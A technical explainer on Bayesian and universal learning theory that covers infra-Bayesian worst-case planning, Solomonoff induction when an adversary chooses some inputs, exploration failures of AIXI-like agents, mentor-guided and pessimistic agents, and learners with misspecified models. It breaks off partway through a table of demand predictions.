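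Players do not need a grain of truth to reach a weaker result. In separate work, Foster and Vohra show that when players respond to calibrated forecasts of each other, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the players' choices may depend on each other as if each had seen part of a shared signal, and no player gains by departing from what their own part recommends.

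### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets the learner replace the single prior with a set of probability distributions, without assigning a probability to each. The learner finds each plan's lowest expected payoff across the set and chooses the plan for which this is highest. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty that cannot be given probabilities.

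Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple learner of this kind. Formally, each member of its set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset b, neither of which is negative. The value of a plan with payoff f is

lowest value, over all members of the set, of λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

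The offset keeps the learner from abandoning a good plan halfway through. Suppose a learner receives a dollar if a light stays off. If the light comes on, the learner can take 50 cents or make a bet that pays a dollar if it wins. The learner doesn't know whether the game is fair or rigged. In the fair game, the light comes on half the time and the bet wins 60% of the time. In the rigged game, the light comes on 10% of the time and the bet always loses.

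| Plan if the light comes on | Expected payoff, fair game | Expected payoff, rigged game | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.80 |
| Take 50 cents | $0.75 | $0.95 | $0.75 |

The learner plans to bet, and then the light comes on. If the learner considered only what could still happen, the worst case for the bet would be the rigged game, where it is worth nothing, and the learner would take the 50 cents. The infra-Bayesian rule instead keeps the expected payoff from the light staying off as an offset, which is 50 cents in the fair game and 90 cents in the rigged one. Betting is therefore still worth $0.80 in the worst case, against $0.75 for taking the 50 cents, so the learner bets as planned. The drawback of this consistency is that money the learner can no longer win affects its choice.

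In one experiment, Aryal and colleagues gave the learner two slot machines. One paid out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the other between 40% and 80%. The probabilities could change at every step, perhaps because of an adversary. The infra-Bayesian learner always plays the second machine, which guarantees that it will win at least 40% of the time on average. It keeps doing so even if the first machine has been paying more, since an adversary could be luring it there. A Bayesian learner might choose either machine, depending on its prior, though Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that with a uniform prior it also chooses the second.

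Another experiment included a possible trap. One machine gave a reward of 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%, and the learner did not know which was which. The world could be safe or risky, and only in a risky world could a play of the better machine also lose 1,000. The regret figures are for runs of 100 plays, with a 1% chance of this loss per play. The Bayesian learners assigned probabilities to the safe and risky worlds, but the infra-Bayesian learner did not.

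| Share of worlds that are risky | Learner | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

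When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian learner did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. This was close to 40, the most it could have lost in a safe world, because it played the worse machine almost every time. It could only learn that the better machine was safe by playing it.

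The Bayesian's disaster is consistent with the bound on log loss, because that bound does not limit the harm from a catastrophe. With a prior weight of 1% on the risky world, the learner's extra log loss is at most ln 100, or about 4.6.

A less extreme prior would also have prevented most of the damage. Playing the better machine loses 10 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 over the other machine if there is no catastrophe, so the better machine is worth avoiding once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. A Bayesian who started at 5% would have had reason to be cautious from the start. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against confident priors than against using priors at all.

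The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which each choice is independent of the others. A more basic difficulty is that someone has to choose the set of distributions. The worst-case guarantee may fail if the set leaves out the true environment, but if the set includes every possible environment, all plans may have the same worst case, giving the learner no reason to prefer one.

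## Can a learner pick out a fixed rule when an adversary chooses the rest of the data?

The adversaries in the last section could choose every observation, but sometimes an adversary controls only part of the data and a fixed rule determines the rest. Suppose a learner sees a sequence of zeros and ones in which an adversary chooses every odd-numbered digit and each even-numbered digit copies the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. Nobody can be expected to predict the odd-numbered digits, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon predict the even-numbered digits correctly.

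Their practical example is a program that learns to read characters. It sees an image, guesses the character, and is then told the answer. The rule that connects images to characters may be fairly simple even if nothing simple determines which image comes next. From here on, "inputs" means the digits that the adversary chooses, and "labels" means the digits that follow the rule.

### Two ways to score a hypothesis

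Suppose the learner has two equally weighted hypotheses. Under A, the inputs are fair coin flips and every label copies its input. Under B, 99% of the inputs are ones and a label copies its input only 60% of the time. The adversary chooses only ones as inputs, so every label is also a one.

| Observation | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
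| Label is 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.594 | 1.188 |

A learner that models inputs and labels jointly multiplies its odds on B by 1.188 with every pair. After 100 pairs, the odds are about 30 million to 1. From then on it gives each correct label a probability of about 60%, even though A's rule for the labels is exactly right. Neither hypothesis is true of the inputs, so the learner is misspecified and settles on the closer one. B is closer because its better description of the inputs outweighs its worse description of the labels.

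A learner can instead use conditional modelling, which scores each hypothesis only on the probability it gives to the labels once the inputs are known. Whatever inputs the adversary chooses, the odds on A then grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, with every pair, and reach about 165 to 1 after ten pairs.

The joint learner could also have avoided the problem by using a larger class, made up of all four combinations of the two input models and the two label rules. If each combination's prior weight is the product of a weight for its input model and a weight for its label rule, the posterior factors in the same way, and the inputs cancel out of the odds between the label rules. The problem therefore comes from tying a good label rule to a bad model of the inputs.

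### Why the universal mixture is harder to fool

The universal mixture M models inputs and labels jointly, but its hypothesis class is so rich that an endless run of ones would not mislead it. If a program chooses the inputs, another program can print the whole sequence, including the labels, and M's total error on that sequence is finite. M also learns the labels with probability one if the inputs are drawn at random from a computable distribution. To mislead M, an adversary therefore has to choose inputs that no program could produce and no such distribution describes.

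Even then, M has some protection, because for every computable hypothesis like B it also contains a corrected version with the same input model and the right label rule. If the correction takes 20 extra bits, the corrected version starts with about a millionth of B's weight. But its weight relative to B's grows by a factor of 1.67 with every pair, whatever the inputs are, so it overtakes B after 28 pairs.

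This argument has a gap, because M also contains hypotheses whose probabilities a computer can only approximate from below. To correct such a hypothesis, we would keep its probability for each input given the past and change its probabilities for the labels. But the probability of the next input given the past is the probability of the longer string divided by that of the shorter one. Both approximations rise as the computer improves them, and their ratio can rise or fall. The corrected hypothesis may therefore not be approximable from below, in which case M does not contain it.

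Hutter asked whether M learns the labels anyway, and Lattimore and colleagues report that experts could not answer the question for six years. The answer depends on a technicality that makes almost no difference elsewhere in the theory.

### Probability reserved for silence

A computer running a program chosen by coin flips may print a few digits and then stop, or run for ever without printing more. M therefore gives some probability to there being no next digit. For example, it might give 60% to a zero, 10% to a one and 30% to no next digit. Solomonoff's normalised version of M divides the probabilities of zero and one by their total, 70%, which gives about 86% and 14%.

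Lattimore and colleagues prove that plain M can fail on the copied digits. They first look for strings after which M gives almost all its probability to silence. For a chosen number n, a program starts with the empty string and keeps improving its approximation to M. Whenever it finds that adding some digit would give a string with probability above 2^(−n), it adds the other digit instead. Each step rules out more than 2^(−n) of M's total probability, which is at most 1, so there are fewer than 2^n steps. At the end, neither continuation has probability above 2^(−n).

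The final string is far more probable than that. A program can print it given only the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to describe, so M gives the string a probability of at least about 1/n². The probability that another digit follows is then at most 2n²/2^n, up to a constant factor. For n = 50 this is about 4 in a trillion. In effect, M puts almost all its probability on the string coming from this program, which will search for ever without printing another digit.

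We then join such strings end to end, choosing n large enough each time to outweigh everything that came before, and write every digit twice. With a few extra instructions, any program that prints one of the original strings and stops can print the doubled version and stop just before the last copy. These instructions reduce the program's contribution to M by only a constant factor. So at infinitely many points where a copy is due, M gives at least some fixed positive probability to no further output, and its probability for the correct digit doesn't converge to 1.

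This failure is less serious than the one in the example with A and B. A few extra instructions can also make any program that has just printed an input print the copy next, so M's probability for the correct label stays above some fixed positive number. Its probability for the wrong label becomes negligible in comparison. A learner that predicts the digit with the higher probability under M will therefore get every label right from some point on.

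### Cutting programs at their first mistake

Lattimore and colleagues prove that normalised M converges for every computable deterministic rule, including rules that apply only at certain points, such as "after three ones in a row comes a zero". At the points where the rule applies, the normalised probability of the correct digit tends to 1, however the adversary chooses the other digits.

The proof considers all the programs that print the sequence so far and then break the rule. Because the rule is computable, a machine can watch a program's output, spot the first digit that breaks the rule, and stop there. Each of these programs thereby becomes a description of one finite string, including where it ends. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program prints exactly the string x and then halts. M's probability for the wrong continuation is then at most a constant times m of that continuation.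 Changing the last digit of a string alters m by at most a constant factor, so if x is the sequence including the correct label,

normalised probability of the wrong label ≤ constant × m(x)/M(x)

The remaining step is to show that m(x)/M(x) tends to zero along every infinite sequence. A string of n zeros shows why this is plausible. M(x) stays above a fixed positive number as n grows, because one short program prints zeros for ever. But m(x) tends to zero, because a program that prints exactly n zeros has to specify n. For the general case, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished result by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky.

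At every point along the actual sequence, the rule must determine whether it applies, though it need not do so on other sequences. A rule could instead abstain by running for ever. For example, it might look for programs that halt and predict a one for each, but never give an answer for the others. The machine would then wait for ever at a digit for which the rule gives no answer, and the proof fails. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails too.

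### How quickly the errors shrink

The 2011 proof gave no rate of convergence, and it relied on a result of which Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) found no public version. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, they give a new proof that does not need that result. Normalised M's error on a label is the probability it gives to the wrong digit. They show that the squares of these errors have a finite sum, so the errors tend to zero. If the sum is S, a learner that predicts the likelier digit gets at most 4S labels wrong, because each wrong prediction means an error of at least one half, which adds at least a quarter to S.

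The proof turns the problem into a game on the branching tree of possible histories. Alice gives each history a weight, which stands for the probability that M gives to a break in the rule at that point. Her weights total at most 1. Bob has one unit of probability to divide among the branches, and he tries to keep his share at each history large compared with Alice's weight there. A program can carry out Bob's strategy, so his probabilities form one of the hypotheses in M. By dominance, M's error at a history is at most a constant times Alice's weight divided by Bob's share.

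Suppose Bob wants to ensure that no path contains 100 histories at which Alice's weight exceeds 1% of his share. Whenever such a path appears, he sends just enough extra probability along it to bring Alice's weight at one of those histories back down to 1% of his share. Sending an amount δ cancels δ/100 of her excess weight at each of the 100 histories, or δ in total. Alice's weights total at most 1, so Bob never runs out of probability to send.

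Bob needs to do this for every threshold at once, which makes the bound slightly weaker. On any path, the weight exceeds 2^(−i) of his share fewer than i(i + 1)2^i times. Errors of about this size therefore add at most a constant times i²/2^i to the sum of squares, and the total over all i is finite. They can add around i² to the sum of the errors themselves, and these amounts have an infinite total.

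When a program generates the whole sequence, the total error is bounded in proportion to the length of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that this bound can fail when an adversary chooses the inputs, although Lattimore and colleagues had suggested that it might hold. Even if every label is zero, an adversary can choose N inputs that make normalised M's total error on the labels at least log N/(log log N)², up to a constant factor. This lower bound grows extremely slowly but without limit. Its proof builds on a strategy for Alice from Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*. The sum in their title is of the ratio m(x)/M(x), which also bounds the error in the 2011 proof.

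The adversary gains this power because M has to divide its probability among all the inputs that might come, while a program that describes one particular history and then breaks the rule puts all its weight on that history. The adversary can steer the sequence towards such histories, where the probability of a break is large compared with the probability M has left for the history.

The known bounds on the squared errors are also much weaker than Solomonoff's. For a general rule of k bits, the bound grows roughly as 4^k, and nobody knows whether it has to grow that fast. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a smaller bound for classifiers, in which each label depends only on the input just before it. If the classifier runs within some fixed time limit, their bound grows only a little faster than k³.

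### Treating one's own actions as data

An agent can also model its data jointly or conditionally, with its actions as the inputs and its observations as the labels. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, models conditionally. It uses a universal mixture of environments, each of which gives probabilities for observations given the actions, and it does not predict its actions. But an agent that is part of the world should arguably treat its actions as events like any others. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the simplest way to do this, joint AIXI, which applies M to the whole history of actions and observations.

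The agent's actions then count as evidence about its environment. Suppose an agent with hypotheses A and B always chooses action 1, and the environment always returns the agent's action as a reward. Each action makes the agent surer of B, because B predicted that the agent would choose 1. The agent ends up believing that the environment copies its actions only 60% of the time, although the environment has copied every one.

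Joint AIXI has a far larger class than this, but it also has M's difficulties. Wyeth and Hutter consider the same environment, in which the reward copies the action. With plain M, some action sequences make the joint agent's combined probability for all the rewards it has seen tend to zero, while ordinary AIXI's never falls below a fixed positive number. With normalised M, the joint agent learns to predict any computable deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

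These results treat the agent's actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Joint AIXI plans its actions using M, so M may contain no hypothesis that describes them, and Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about which actions it would choose. It may never choose the harmful actions, so the failure shows only that a general guarantee is missing. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if the agent gives independent weights to hypotheses about its own behaviour and hypotheses about its environment, the two parts separate, as they did for the learner with four combinations. Its predictions of the environment are then essentially those of ordinary AIXI. But this assumes that the agent can learn nothing about how the world works from its own actions, and an agent that is part of the world might not want to assume that.

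### Rules that involve chance

Now suppose that each label copies its input with probability 75%, while the adversary still chooses the inputs. The proof for normalised M no longer works, because it relies on cutting each program's output at the first digit that breaks the rule. A rule like this one allows either digit, so no digit can break it.

Dominance would also prevent M from giving wrong probabilities for the labels for ever if M's class contained a hybrid hypothesis that gives the right probabilities for the labels and M's own probabilities for the inputs. If M kept getting the labels' probabilities wrong, the hybrid would do better and better relative to M, which dominance forbids for any hypothesis in the class. But the hybrid requires M's probability for each input given the past, and a computer cannot approximate this ratio from below.

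A theorem about gambling shows how serious this obstacle is. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on every digit of a sequence at fair odds. If the strategy is computable, we can split it between two gamblers who also start with one dollar, one making only the bets on odd positions and the other only those on even positions. The original gambler's fortune is the product of the other two, so if it grows without limit, at least one of theirs must too. *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* (Muchnik, 2008) proves that strategies a computer can only approximate from below cannot always be split in this way.

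Chernov, Shen and colleagues call this result Muchnik's paradox in *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*. If two referees take turns tossing a coin, the full sequence of tosses can be non-random even though neither referee's tosses show any detectable flaw, even to someone who knows all the earlier tosses. M's bets can also only be approximated from below, so we cannot simply separate its bets on labels from its bets on inputs. This doesn't prove that M fails to learn rules involving chance, but a proof that it succeeds would need some other idea.

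Lattimore and colleagues listed the problem as open in 2011. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter still called it open and thought a positive answer unlikely. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, solves it for a different universal mixture but says it remains open for ordinary M.

Kusum's mixture contains programs that can consult a reflective oracle, the device from the last section that answers questions about programs that consult it. A program can use the oracle to calculate the mixture's predictions to any accuracy. The hybrid is therefore in the class, and the comparison is valid.

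Suppose the true probability that a label copies its input is 75%, but the mixture gives 60%. The hybrid gives 75%, and its average gain in log probability on that label is

0.75 ln(0.75/0.60) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.40) ≈ 0.05

By dominance, the hybrid's total gain can never exceed a fixed limit. If that limit is 69, which corresponds to 100 bits, the mixture can make at most about 1,400 errors of this size on average. Kusum proves in general that the expected sum of the squared errors on the labels is at most about 0.35 times the length of the rule in bits, plus a constant. This bound has the same form as Solomonoff's bound for a sequence generated entirely by a computable source.

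The rule can be vague, saying only that the probability of a one lies between 30% and 50% after certain histories. The hybrid then copies the mixture's prediction if it falls in this range and otherwise uses the nearer endpoint. The mixture's predictions approach the range with probability one, however the true probabilities vary within it.

Like M, a reflective oracle is not available in practice. Still, the result suggests that the difficulty with ordinary M comes less from the adversary's power than from M's inability to include hypotheses about its own predictions. A forum post, *Subsequence Induction (draft)*, outlines a related idea for learners with limited computing time. Each hypothesis may predict only some of the digits, and for the others the learner uses its own probability as the hypothesis's prediction. If no hypothesis predicts the inputs, the learner updates its weights only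 on the labels.

### Predicting the labels given the inputs

A learner that knows which digits are labels can avoid all these difficulties by modelling only the labels. For inputs x₁, x₂, … and labels y₁, y₂, …, its mixture is

ξ(labels given inputs) = Σ w_ν × ν(y₁ given x₁) × ν(y₂ given x₂) × …

where the sum runs over the label rules ν and w_ν is the prior weight of each. No probabilities for the inputs appear. The mixture is never less than w times the true rule's probability for the labels, where w is the true rule's prior weight, so dominance holds for every sequence of inputs. The proof of Solomonoff's bound then works as before, with the inputs held fixed.

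Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, state the result for inputs from "an arbitrary mechanism". The expected sum of squared Hellinger distances between the learner's predictions and the true probabilities is at most ln(1/w), the same bound as when the whole sequence comes from a source in the learner's class. Their bound for MDL is again much weaker, at 21/w. The rules may depend on past labels as well as inputs.

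The universal version of this bound depends only on the length of the label rule. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that Solomonoff's bound "holds unchanged" for classification. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a realistic model of which films exist would be very complex. Solomonoff's bound for the whole sequence grows with the complexity of both the rule and the model. If a deterministic classifier takes 1,000 bits to describe, the conditional mixture's total error on the labels is at most about 693 plus a constant, even if an adversary picks the films. For joint prediction with normalised M, no finite bound on the total error holds for all choices of inputs.

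Joint modelling still has one advantage in that nobody has to say in advance where the rule applies. Normalised M can learn a pattern that appears only after three ones in a row. With a conditional learner, someone must mark the digits it should predict.

If the rule involves chance, the conditional guarantee also requires that the inputs carry no information about future noise. Chernov and colleagues compare this to a lottery. We would suspect the organisers if someone could compute the winning numbers from the previous day's newspaper, but not if the numbers appeared in the next day's paper. Similarly, an adversary may see all the earlier labels before choosing each input, but not the next label.

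Suppose each label copies its input 75% of the time, and an adversary that chooses the inputs knows in advance which labels will copy. It shows a one before every label that will copy and a zero before every label that won't, so every label is a one. After each zero, a learner that is certain of the 75% rule gives a one a probability of only 25%, even though a one always follows. The rule is still correct about how often labels copy their inputs, but it no longer gives the right probabilities once the input is known.

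Without such foresight, the adversary cannot keep the conditional learner's predictions wrong for ever, but it can keep the learner from identifying the rule. If the adversary shows only ones as inputs, "copy the input" and "always one" predict the same labels, so the odds between them never change. The first zero input would rule out whichever rule is wrong.

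## How can a learner's own actions keep it from finding out the truth?

In the last section, an adversary never showed the learner a zero, so the learner couldn't tell "copy the input" from "always one". A learner that acts can create the same problem for itself, because it gets evidence only about the actions it tries.

Suppose that a learner chooses between two options in every round. It knows that the first pays 0.5. The second always pays the same amount, either 0.6 or 0.4, and the learner gives 0.6 a probability of 45%. The expected payoff of the second option is

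0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.49

A learner that maximises its next payoff therefore takes the 0.5. Like the learner at the two slot machines in the first section, it learns nothing from this choice, so its belief stays at 45% and it takes the first option for ever. If the second option pays 0.6, the learner gets 0.1 less than it could in every round.

Trying the second option once would settle the matter, and this is worthwhile even for a learner with very little patience. If the learner values each round's payoff at a fraction γ of the payoff in the round before, a single try is the better plan whenever γ is above about 0.18.

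### Patient learners also stop too soon

Patience helps less if the payoffs are random. Suppose the first option pays a dollar half the time, and the second pays a dollar either 60% or 40% of the time. Each success with the second option multiplies the odds that its rate is 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. With γ = 0.9 and the same 45% starting belief in the 60% rate, the best plan is to try the second option until failures outnumber successes by two, then abandon it permanently. The learner's belief in the 60% rate has by then fallen to about 27%.

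If the second option really succeeds 60% of the time, failures will still at some point outnumber successes by two with probability (0.4/0.6)², or about 44%. With γ = 0.99, the learner keeps trying it until failures outnumber successes by five. This reduces the chance of wrongly giving up to about 13%, but the chance stays above zero for every γ below 1.

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild proved that a shop experimenting with two prices may settle on the worse one for ever, even if it plans its experiments optimally. Economists call this incomplete learning. Misleading evidence is no more common for the shop than for a learner that only watches. But a learner that only watches goes on to see the evidence that corrects it, while the shop can stop trying the better price because misleading evidence has made that price look worse.

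### Why determinism no longer protects the learner

The error bound for deterministic environments says nothing about the payoffs of actions the learner never takes.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 before some step i and 1 from then on. The learner puts half its prior weight on the hypothesis that the second action always gives 0, and divides the rest among the possible values of i, with less weight on later ones. Its discount factor γ is 0.9.

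At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives a reward of 1, so it is worth a try. But suppose the learner tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now about 99% sure that the switch will never come, and another try would have a value of at most 0.455 per step, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. The learner finds out nothing new by taking the safe action, so it never tries the second one again. If the switch comes at step 101, the learner gets half the reward it could have had from then on.

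In 2010 Laurent Orseau showed that Hutter's Bayesian agent AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. This disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would eventually do as well as possible on average in every computable environment. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), Orseau's proof applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

Lattimore and Hutter extended the negative result beyond Bayesian agents. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its future rewards approach the best achievable from its current position, in every environment of a class. Suppose that the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing. After some point, a strongly optimal agent must never again choose "down" many times in a row. A second environment is the same up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks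 a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The agent never makes such a run, so it gets the same rewards in both environments, never more than 0.5 a step. In the second environment, always choosing "down" from that point would be worth at least 0.75 a step, even counting the unrewarded run. Therefore no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all computable deterministic environments.

### A prior that expects punishment

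The learner at the slot machines never tried the right-hand machine because it feared breaking both. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) generalizes this kind of fear. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. For any computable policy, even doing nothing all day, the paper constructs a prior that makes AIXI stick to it.

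Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The prior combines an ordinary universal mixture with one additional environment, and gives the mixture ε times the weight of the environment, for a small ε. The additional environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, the reward is always 0.

While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior give the same probabilities to everything it sees. The probability of punishment therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is about 99% for ε = 0.01. A deviation can earn at most 1 if there is no punishment, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. The agent follows the policy if the policy's expected value under the ordinary mixture is more than 0.01. If it is lower, the agent has little to lose and may deviate.

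AIXI gives positive weight to every computable environment and learns to predict the consequences of what it actually does. Leike and Hutter show that its performance can depend heavily on the choice of programming language, unlike Solomonoff's error bound. For any computable policy, however poor, an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI earn almost exactly the same reward as that policy.

Such a prior is contrived, since the language has to give one particular threat a very short description. But the construction proves that a prior can include every computable environment and still lead to terrible decisions. Anyone arguing that a Bayesian agent will act well therefore has to address how its prior divides weight among environments.

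### Optimists and random explorers

Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2012 that an agent should act on the most favourable hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. In the opening example, such an agent assumes that the second option yields 0.6, tries it and finds out whether it does.

If the learner has a finite list of deterministic environments, one wrong prediction rules out a hypothesis. The optimist acts on the remaining hypothesis that predicts the most reward. As long as that hypothesis keeps predicting correctly, the optimist does at least as well as it would if it knew the truth, because the true environment is also on the list and its predicted reward is no higher. Each false hypothesis can be ruled out only once, so with N hypotheses the optimist's predictions can fail at most N − 1 times.

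In a stochastic environment, the data may never strictly contradict a false hypothesis, so the optimist needs a threshold. It discards any hypothesis that makes the data less than, for example, a thousandth as probable as the best one does. A run of bad luck could make it discard the truth, but by Ville's inequality, each rival has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever making the data over 1,000 times as probable as the truth does. With ten rivals, the optimist keeps the truth with a probability of at least 99%. In the example with random payoffs, it abandons the second option only when failures outnumber successes by 18. If the option is the better one, this happens less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 44% for the Bayesian with γ = 0.9. If it is the worse one, the optimist takes about 90 tries on average to give it up.

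This method does not extend easily to infinite classes, which may always contain another hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff and still fits the data. Random exploration works for some infinite classes. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that usually follows the best plan for the first hypothesis on its list that fits the data, but at step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts have to get longer because some payoffs, like the one that a run of "down" unlocks, appear only after many unusual actions in a row. In its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts, which total roughly a hundred steps.

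If γ is constant, this agent's shortfall from the best achievable, averaged over time, tends to zero in every computable deterministic environment. Lattimore and Hutter call this weak asymptotic optimality. They also show that no agent whose planning horizon grows in proportion to its age can achieve it, because exploring far enough would take up a fixed share of the agent's time.

Thompson sampling, which acts on random draws from the posterior, achieves weak asymptotic optimality in stochastic environments as well. Cohen and colleagues explain that this works because the posterior probability of the truth does not tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing the truth and gains unlimited experience of the best policy. If a false hypothesis predicts something better, the agent tests the prediction whenever it draws that hypothesis. In the opening example, the chance that ten draws all miss the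 0.6 hypothesis is about 0.25%. Even with the punishment prior above, the agent would draw a hypothesis without the added threat about once in a hundred draws.

An agent called Inq does better still and is strongly asymptotically optimal if γ is constant. It explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. This result does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof, because that proof needs an environment whose reward can be placed where a fixed sequence of actions will miss it, and the reward can't be kept from Inq this way when its exploration is random.

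### When exploring is fatal

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since nothing it could do there would be better.

Cohen and colleagues prove that these guarantees lead an agent into such traps. If the agent tries some sequence of actions only finitely many times, then some computable environment fits everything it has seen and would give it the maximum reward for ever after one more try. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this possibility, so it has to keep trying every sequence of actions. If some of those tries each have at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 of them is less than 1%.

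If the true environment does not offer near-maximal rewards for ever, the theorem implies that such an agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it loses all realistic opportunities to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an agent with normal abilities generally has some way to destroy itself. One of the researchers remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

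The theorem does not establish how soon disaster comes. If each of Lattimore and Hutter's 14 bursts had a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent would have about an 87% chance of surviving its first million steps. An agent can also explore only where mistakes do little harm, if its designers give up the guarantee for every computable environment. An agent may have to remain ignorant of some things to survive, and Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high.

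### Asking a mentor or assuming the worst

A learner can find out about dangerous options by watching someone who already knows how to handle them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on how much it expects the mentor's actions to change its beliefs about both the environment and the mentor.

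In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of asking for help tends to zero. The theorem requires that Mentee's hypotheses include the mentor's actual policy and that Mentee does not plan further and further ahead over time. The mentor need not be an expert. In a simple test environment with a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and agents that explored for themselves. But the theorem guarantees only that Mentee will do at least as well as the mentor. If the mentor never takes the second option in the opening example, Mentee may never find out that this option yields a reward of 0.6.

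Cohen and colleagues also consider mentors who veto dangerous actions as they come up. They think this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But people often avoid dangerous sequences of actions just because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise one if an agent proposed it.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a system should judge an action's risk by the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, and reject the action if that risk is too high. One way to define "plausible" is to keep every hypothesis whose posterior has never fallen below 1% of its prior. If the true hypothesis is included at the start, Ville's inequality implies that it is kept for ever with a probability of at least 99%. As long as it is kept, the true risk is never higher than the risk the system calculates.

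A pessimist of this kind would never try the second option in the opening example, because 0.4 always remains plausible. It avoids a possible loss of 0.1 but never finds out the truth. Such caution makes sense when the loss could be fatal, but not when it is at most 0.1. Pessimism therefore seems more useful as a check on harmful actions than as a general rule for choosing between payoffs.

### Acting on a false model

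So far, the truth has been among the learner's hypotheses. Berk's theorem shows that if a learner is misspecified and only observes, its posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. If the learner acts, its actions may change which hypotheses are closest.

Suppose a seller believes that raising the price by a dollar loses one sale a day, when in fact it loses two. True daily sales average 15 minus twice the price, but the seller assumes that they average some unknown number a minus the price, and tries to learn a. If the seller charges $5, it sells 5 a day on average and concludes that a is 10. Given that belief, $5 is the best price, so the seller keeps charging it. It takes $25 a day and sees exactly the sales it expects, but it would take about $28 if it charged $3.75.

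Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the term Berk-Nash equilibrium for this situation in 2016. In such an equilibrium, the learner's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief is the closest available to the data that the action produces. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto prove that the posterior concentrates on hypotheses whose average KL divergence from the truth is close to the minimum, with each action weighted by how often the learner has taken it. If those frequencies converge, the limit is an equilibrium of this general kind.

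In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko showed that a seller with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its price for ever. For example, suppose the seller considers only two values of a, 12 for strong demand and 8 for weak demand. The best price is $6 if demand is strong and $4 if it is weak, and the seller charges one or the other. The table shows the average daily sales that each hypothesis predicts, along with the true averages for the price-sensitive customers above and for a less sensitive group. The less sensitive group's daily purchases fall by only half a sale for each extra dollar.

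| Price | Predicted, strong demand | Predicted, weak demand | True, sensitive customers | True, less sensitive customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| $6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |

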